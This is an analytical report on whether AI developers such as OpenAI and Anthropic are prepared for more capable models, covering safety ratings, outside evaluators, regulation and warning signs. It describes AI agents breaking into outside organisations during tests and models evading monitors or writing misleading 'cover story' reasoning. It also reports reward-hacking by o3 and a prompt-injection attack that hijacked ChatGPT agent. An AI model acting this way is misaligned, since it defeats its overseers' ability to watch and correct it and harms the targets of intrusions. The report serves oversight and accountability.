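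OpenAI could reasonably answer that nobody can write a good standard for abilities that no model has yet shown, and that it took the July incident to reveal how little a sandbox could be trusted. This is persuasive about the details but much less so about monitoring, since a company can know that it should watch its agents while they practise breaking into computers without having seen a Critical model. On 20 September, an agent also found a gap that had survived all of August's hardening, which suggests that a few weeks was too short for the work.

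The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about whether OpenAI was willing to stop and the other about whether it was prepared. The evidence that it was willing is fairly good. But readiness means having safeguards in place before the capability arrives, and on 7 August OpenAI did not have them for training or internal use. Its claim to have been ready for the 3 September release is stronger, although the British result and Astra's ability to evade monitors are reasons for doubt.

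By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing to make advance preparation a rule for the whole industry. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first such level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The company would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce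 the limits.

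## What outsiders can check

OpenAI supplied most of the evidence for its own claim that it was ready to release Astra. Most people outside a company can check such a claim only by reading what the company publishes. The other ways are to use whatever access the company offers or to rely on a government that can compel it to answer.

### How the raters work

Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute first gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

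Each expert read the evidence for the areas they knew best and gave each company a single letter grade per area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them by area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
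|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety is the area most closely related to readiness. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks such as loss of control, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Planning at Anthropic and OpenAI is probably worse than their D+ grades suggest. The experts found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three companies, and placed them above the rest only because of their research and their help to outsiders. One expert called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

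Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall score, so a company with an F in it and a B in the other five areas would average 2.5 and come second in the table. The last column is therefore a better guide to planning for loss of control than the overall ranking.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only the published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method, which applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies' frameworks. The criteria come from risk management in other dangerous industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Because the weights are fixed, two people who disagree about a score can find the criterion they disagree on. They can't do this with the Future of Life Institute's grades, because the experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades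 confidential.

In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Google DeepMind scored low despite some good safety research because its framework contained few firm commitments. SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

The two ratings are less independent than they look. For the frameworks area, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the institute's own experts do the grading. If both rank Anthropic's framework first, the second ranking adds only a little evidence to the first.

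### Do the ratings measure safety or openness?

The raters see mostly what companies choose to publish, so they may be rewarding openness rather than safety. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out, only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and those five took the top five places.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. xAI had answered every earlier survey but skipped this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

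Still, whether a company answered the survey can't explain much of the ranking. Z.ai answered it and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not and scored 0.87. xAI didn't answer either, but the experts also gave it a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. That is a large omission, because many other safeguards become useless once someone steals the weights.

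In its defence, the institute says it chose indicators on which public evidence shows real differences between companies. The experts also mark companies down when their conduct contradicts their documents. Meta, for example, lost marks on whistleblowing because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, even though its written policy was reasonable. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), experts also stressed the gap between published frameworks and actual practice.

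This defence works better for the low grades than for the high ones. The institute, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran broad tests and used outside testers. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running without its misalignment monitors. No reader of OpenAI's system cards could have known that the monitors would be off.

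### Testing models before release

Outsiders need a company's permission to learn more than it publishes. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The outside teams use their own methods, and for GPT-5 they assessed the model's ability to work alone for long periods, to deceive and scheme, to plan laboratory work and to attack computer systems.

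Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports, for example, that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and let the attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

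A working attack like that is hard to dispute, whereas finding nothing would have shown much less. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, makes a similar point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He says it is very difficult to ensure that a model's test results mean much outside the settings where it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system of many agents. The July break-in involved hundreds of agents.

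The timing of outside tests also limits what they reveal about readiness. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, but published its worrying result on supply-chain attacks 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known earlier, but the public could not have used the result to question the release. Outside tests can also finish too late to inform a company's decisions about internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had completed their testing only after a period of broad internal use. No other company commented on this, so the others may be no better.

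### Checking a company's own conclusions

Some outsiders examine a company's records and reasoning instead of testing its model. After the July break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

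There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) More staff and time would have helped, but a company whose agents exchange tens of thousands of messages will always produce more evidence than a small team can read.

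OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they said the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. Unusually, they also disclosed that concern about future access affected what they wrote and redacted. If they were too harsh, developers might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident. A contract could not remove this pressure while access depends on an invitation.

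The outside evaluator METR reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports in the year to October 2026, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In some circumstances, version 3 of Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to see a report with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. A reviewer can tell readers whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion, but one who works only from the report can't easily find out what the company left out or never looked for. Anthropic itself didn't notice the eleven-month gap in its classifiers until August, so a review of its earlier reports might well have missed it too.

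METR had much more internal access for its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

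That reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would make the problem under study worse. But readers get a conclusion and little of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and outsiders cannot check whether that is the case.

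### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

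OpenAI then set out four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company is badly prepared, because no one could use that finding in an attack and the company could not fix the problem in a few weeks.

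In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less than they had promised, according to people who spoke to Reuters. These people said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies worried that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors, and considered having employees watch them work. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of any report.

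Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits on publishing |
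|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess models, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; redactions for customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | Redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
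| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Reports to follow |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only staff use | Redactions; no results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which the companies haven't defined | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

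### Has the promise been kept?

Anthropic has given METR close to the access that Amodei described. The first major test of METR's freedom to publish, its study of Anthropic's research pace, went less well. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR had begun the work weeks before that announcement, so the narrower terms may apply only to later reports. If so, the next report should contain much more evidence.

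Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was odder. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial dependence on it. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it would still have a commercial reason to stay on good terms. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

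OpenAI hasn't yet provided the employee-like access that Altman promised. The access described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is "not comparable" to that. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, calls the pilot a first step. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

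None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might learn what staff are worried about. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee with something awkward to report would presumably hesitate. OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this.

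The company replies that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as a pilot, and Transluce plans a longer follow-up in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. The pilot also has good features. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and facilities. It will also publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is useful because refusals are often informative and outsiders rarely hear about them.

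Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could matter a lot inside the company, because the directors would get evidence that the chief executive hadn't filtered. The rule against publishing results on models that only staff use is a serious loss for the public. These are usually a company's most capable models, and if Transluce found that OpenAI was unready for one of them, people outside might not know.

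thezvi notices a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will study how models behave and whether tests and monitors work. These are probably harder and more important questions than compliance. But the compliance question is the one that an outsider with access to minutes and dates could actually settle. For instance, someone could look up when OpenAI finished its internal standard for Critical models, if it has one, and so establish whether restarting the big training run on 28 August broke the framework.

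### What the law requires

Laws can require a company to disclose information it would rather keep private, but existing laws mostly require developers to write and follow their own safety rules.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

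The hypothetical developer Larkfield, whose framework had no rule for internal use, would violate California law, which requires a framework to address that risk. But the law sets no standard for how well it must do so. Larkfield could add a paragraph promising to monitor internal models "as appropriate", and the state would then have to argue about what was appropriate. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, since the requirement applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

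A lawsuit could reveal more than the routine reports do, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make executives testify under oath. No embedded evaluator can do that. In California's November case against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Lawsuits are slow, though, and they examine decisions the company has already made.

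New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of identifying them. These duties closely resemble California's. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess developers and publish annual reports. That office could do more than check paperwork if it hires people who can judge whether a safeguard works.

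Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but their value depends on what the auditors have to check. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can catch broken commitments, but would have to pass a company that kept weak ones. The date is also a problem, because if the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow roughly ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028. California's registry of auditors may help companies and the public find qualified people in the meantime, but it doesn't give auditors anything to inspect.

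The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and in serious cases restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

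Most developers show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office its framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The company must also involve independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

The code also comes closer than the American laws to requiring companies to report on their readiness. A company has to define levels of risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each, and estimate, as a range or a set of probabilities, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. The code doesn't require the company to say when it expects to finish the safeguards, but officials could ask, and the difference between the two dates would give them the margin. Internal use is again the weak spot, because a company doesn't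 have to report on a model until it brings it to market, and some models never reach the market.

### Who sets the standard for the checkers?

Amodei's promise, Altman's promise and the White House accord of September 2026 left much the same details open. The accord commits the companies that signed it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Reuters notes that it did not specify how the reviews should work. So each company negotiates with each evaluator separately, and an evaluator that asks for too much can lose the job to a less demanding one.

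Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. It could help a great deal if it set minimum requirements for access, publication and staff interviews, because a company could then no longer describe six weeks with a handful of models as an embedded evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that evaluators need someone to pay them. The body could also spread that cost through a common fund, which would let companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

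But a body that developers control could also set the minimum at whatever they already do. Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. More than 200 researchers have also signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A quick way to judge the new body will be to compare its publication rules with AEF-1 and the letter, and see whether they are stricter or looser. It will matter just as much whether its standards say how good a safeguard has to be. If they cover only how evaluators should behave, even a perfectly independent audit would measure a company against its own rules.

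### Which questions outsiders can answer

| Question about readiness | Access that helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer said which safeguards each danger threshold requires? | Public documents | Four of the nine rated companies have published no framework |
| Is it meeting its own published dates? | Public documents, if it keeps a dated roadmap | The company usually judges for itself whether it has met a goal |
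| Has a model reached a danger threshold? | Tests by government institutes and other outsiders | A failed task proves little, and results may appear after release |
| Do refusals and filters withstand attack? | Outside attacks before release | Attackers get more time than testers |
| Do monitors catch a model that misbehaves in training? | Embedded evaluators with records of training runs | They may see only the runs the company selects |
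| Is the company ready for the models its staff already use? | Embedded evaluators; California's confidential summaries | The public may never see the answer |
| Did the company follow its own framework? | Courts and regulators; later, auditors | None of OpenAI's four pilot assessments covers this, and a company can comply with weak rules |
| Could a leading state steal the weights? | None | No outside tester has a major intelligence service's resources, and a theft might go unnoticed |
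| Will the next model's safeguards be ready in time? | None; roadmaps and the EU's required forecasts each give part of the answer | No developer publishes both dates with probabilities |
| Is the remaining risk small enough? | None | Evidence can narrow the estimate of the risk, but people still have to decide how much to accept |

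## What signs that a developer is not on track mean

Outsiders can observe so little directly that much of the public argument about readiness relies on indirect signs. When a safety researcher resigns, a system card comes out late or a company stops a training run, commentators conclude that the developer is unprepared. Some of these signs are informative, but others would be almost as common at a developer that was on track.

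### How much a sign should change one's mind

It helps to first identify which standard a sign concerns: the company's own schedule, its own rules, or what safety requires. Good evidence that a company has fallen short of one standard may reveal little about whether it meets the others.

The next step is to ask how much likelier the sign is from an unready developer than from a ready one. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a probability:

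odds of being unready after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if unready ÷ chance if ready)

Suppose someone starts with 1 to 1 odds that a developer is unready, then sees a sign that is twice as likely from an unready developer as from a ready one. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. How much more likely the sign is from an unready developer matters more than how alarming it is. If 90% of unready developers and 80% of ready ones showed some dramatic sign, seeing it would raise the probability only from 50% to 53%.

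A second, unrelated sign of the same strength would make the odds 4 to 1, or 80%. But signs often share a cause. If a chief executive brings a launch forward by two weeks, testers lose time and the staff writing the system card finish late. Suppose that, among developers who have shortened their testing, 80% of the unready ones and 75% of the ready ones also publish the system card late. The late system card then multiplies the odds by only 0.80 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.07, which raises the probability that the developer is unready from 67% to 68%. Someone who treated the two signs as unrelated would be far too confident.

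Nobody has a sample of ready and unready developers from which to calculate these ratios, so any number is a judgement. The method is still useful because it makes people consider what a ready developer would have done in the same situation, which they can easily forget to do when the news is bad.

### What insiders have said

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024. After resigning, he wrote that OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to "getting ready for the next generations of models", including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, resistance to attack, alignment and the effects on society. He thought these problems were hard to get right, and was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts his complaint that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing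 power. Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if meeting that bar delayed releases.

Leike's warning is unusually relevant to readiness because it concerned where the company was heading as well as how it was doing at the time. It also included a claim that others could check, and Fortune's sources soon said that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised. But Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* that his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The two men presumably knew much the same facts.

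Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on readiness for AGI, left the company in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and nor was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, though people often quote it as an accusation. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready "at the relevant time" as a separate question, and said the answer depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems proved to be. A company could therefore be unready for AGI in 2024 and still be on schedule.

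By September 2026 there was less time left. Pachocki (2026), writing in *An Alien Mind* as OpenAI's chief scientist, said that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also worried that nobody was prepared for what would follow if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly. His most useful evidence was about monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had made this monitoring its main way of checking whether alignment training works, but the company's tests showed that it was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and training has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

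Pachocki's essay is about what safety requires and does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule. He thought Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing three days earlier, was much better aligned than its predecessor. But alignment can improve and still fall behind what safety requires. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a researcher's post from that March, had already argued that alignment was improving, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of greater capability.

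### The employees' letter and the Axios report

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's head of safety signed, as did Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, and Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

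The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder observed that its signers disagreed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that one OpenAI signer described a deadly race, while another said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Micah Carroll of OpenAI came closest to a claim about readiness, worrying that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they think their own employer is behind.

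Staff signatures can easily mislead as a sign that a developer is not on track. thezvi cites a count, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Anthropic's share is probably higher because the company attracts people who worry about AI, and because they found it easy to sign a letter their chief executive had signed, not because it is three times as unready as OpenAI.

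Axios published a more alarming account in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

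OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The last point matters because one option under debate was to keep the strongest models for internal use only. That would help a great deal if a model is unsafe to release mainly because criminals could misuse it, but if nobody can reliably control the model, the company is not ready to use it internally either.

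The report is a poor guide to how many employees are afraid, because it has only somewhat more than two dozen sources, the two companies employ roughly 16,000 people, and reporters tend to hear from the worried ones. It is better evidence on hidden reasoning, because Pachocki had published a similar concern under his own name. Both accounts may come from the same internal tests, so they should count for less than two independent discoveries.

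### What insiders know, and what they stand to gain

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they see models and decisions that nobody else does. This advantage has probably grown. When Brundage left in 2024, he thought the companies' internal models were not much more capable than what the public could already use. By November 2026, Mills's sources were describing unreleased models as far more powerful than anything on sale. Fortune (2026) relayed the claim, in a report on an Anthropic researcher's resignation, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, it matters because senior people see more of the company, though they may also have thought longest about worst cases.

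Most employees know only part of what is happening at their company. An alignment researcher may know that her team lacks computing power without knowing that the security team has just doubled in size. Some accounts are also second-hand. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs a different company, Every, described researchers' concerns about how widespread the problem had been.

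Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI board committee that reviews safety decisions, argued in a series of lectures that there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. He called existing fixes "promising but partial" and said developers might have to slow down or stop. He was speaking for himself, and he admitted that no model or set of past cases could supply a probability. His lectures are therefore an informed judgement about the whole field, not a finding by the committee about OpenAI.

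A warning is more credible when the person giving it risks losing something by speaking. In 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a forum post that collected the news as it came out, also records the claims that OpenAI threatened the equity of people who refused to sign and that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up all of his. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that the provision should not have been in the documents. Someone with mild doubts is unlikely to risk that much money to express them. Taking the risk is therefore evidence that a person is sincere, though they may still be wrong about the facts.

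Critics have long suspected that such warnings are self-serving. Axios reported in 2024 that some saw doomsday scenarios as a way for AI researchers to flatter themselves about the power of what they were building, while distracting from concrete harms such as discrimination and scams. Brundage said that people often dismissed claims of urgency from industry as hype, and one of his reasons for leaving was to be more independent. People who leave can still have interests of their own, though. Leike, for example, soon joined a competitor.

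A hype motive makes warnings more likely whether or not the developer is ready, so it pulls the ratio towards 1. How far depends on the content of the warning. A claim that a model is frighteningly clever could also serve as an advertisement, but a claim that the company deprived its safety team of computers, or that its monitors are failing, is much worse for business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while reassuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Warnings like those in Mills's report make both tasks harder. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading on the day the report came out, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, although a share price can fall for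 many reasons.

### Shortened testing and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model before release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities had come to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. It released o3 that month. METR, which had about three weeks with the model, found that o3 sometimes cheated by exploiting how tasks were scored. METR cautioned that its testing had been short and had used only simple scaffolding.

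Automation can fairly explain part of the change, since a ready developer would also want its tests to run faster. It explains much less of the cut in time for human experts, who don't work 25 times as fast as they did in 2023. A cut in total testing time might therefore justify a ratio only slightly above 1, while a cut in the time for expert attacks or laboratory studies might justify a much higher one. OpenAI could shorten its tests without breaking a rule, because its framework sets no minimum number of days, but the sign concerns what safety requires.

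Google was late to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available on 25 March 2025 but published no model card, its version of a system card, until mid-April. The company described the early release as experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. Fuller results, published later, showed that the model had set off an early-warning alert for hacking ability, though Google judged it to be below the critical level. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

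A late report is stronger evidence of poor transparency than of poor safeguards, because a developer may finish the tests long before it writes them up for the public. In this case, though, users had the model for weeks before they could learn about an important result. The same delay would be a more serious sign in 2026, because it may now also break California's disclosure law, which gives a ready developer more reason to publish on time.

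### Missed dates and loosened rules

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May. In July, xAI released Grok 4, a much stronger model than its predecessor, but it did not publish the finished framework until August.

xAI's missed deadline was worse than Anthropic's decision in 2026 to move one of its security goals, which Anthropic announced in advance and explained. Ready and unready developers both reschedule projects, so an announced change with a plausible reason is very weak evidence that a developer is unready. Missing a deadline without comment is stronger evidence, especially if the developer releases a more capable model before it finishes the work. xAI's missing document should have set out which safeguards Grok 4 needed.

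The timing of a rule change can be harder to interpret. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, days before it first had to meet that standard with Claude Opus 4. An unready company would have an obvious motive to do this, but a ready company may also discover at that point that the wording is wrong, because people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the company could have met the old standard. Loosening the rule gains little for a company that could have met it, but for one that could not, the change turns a breach into compliance without making anything safer. Anthropic then applied the revised protections to Opus 4, which shows that it met the new standard but not whether it could have met the old one.

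A developer that loosens a rule could make the change much less suspicious by publishing an assessment against both the old and new versions. Without one, it seems reasonable to treat a rule loosened in the last few weeks before a threshold as a fairly strong sign that the developer is not on track, and the same change made a year earlier as a weak sign.

### Departures

*One exit after another* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI very publicly in one week of February 2026. Tech Brew thought they shared ethical concerns but noted that their exact reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote a two-page letter saying the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. An OpenAI researcher objected in the New York Times to advertising in ChatGPT, a concern that has little to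 do with whether the company is ready for a stronger model.

Clusters of departures like this are less meaningful than they look. Suppose the three companies together employ 300 people whose departure would make the news, and 15% of them leave each year for unrelated reasons. That is 45 departures a year, or about 0.87 a week. If they leave independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often random events occur, gives about a 1.2% chance of four or more departures in any particular week. The chance of at least one such week in a year is about 46%, so ordinary turnover would produce one almost every other year even if all three companies were ready.

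Anthropic's new policy dropped its promise to pause about two weeks after Sharma's letter, but nothing public shows that one led to the other. Departures are more informative when the person had a relevant job and makes specific complaints that others can later confirm, as Leike did. Several signs can also come from the same dispute. Leike's resignation, his public criticism and the end of his team all came within days and probably had much the same causes, so they amount to one strong sign rather than three.

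### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

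Even a ready developer will occasionally misconfigure a test, so the mistake itself is only moderately informative. The months Anthropic took to notice it are a much worse sign. A ready developer has working monitors, and if a model breaks into another company, they should catch it within hours or days. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's July incident. How a company learns of an incident is often a better sign of its readiness than the incident itself, and by that measure Anthropic did poorly in the spring.

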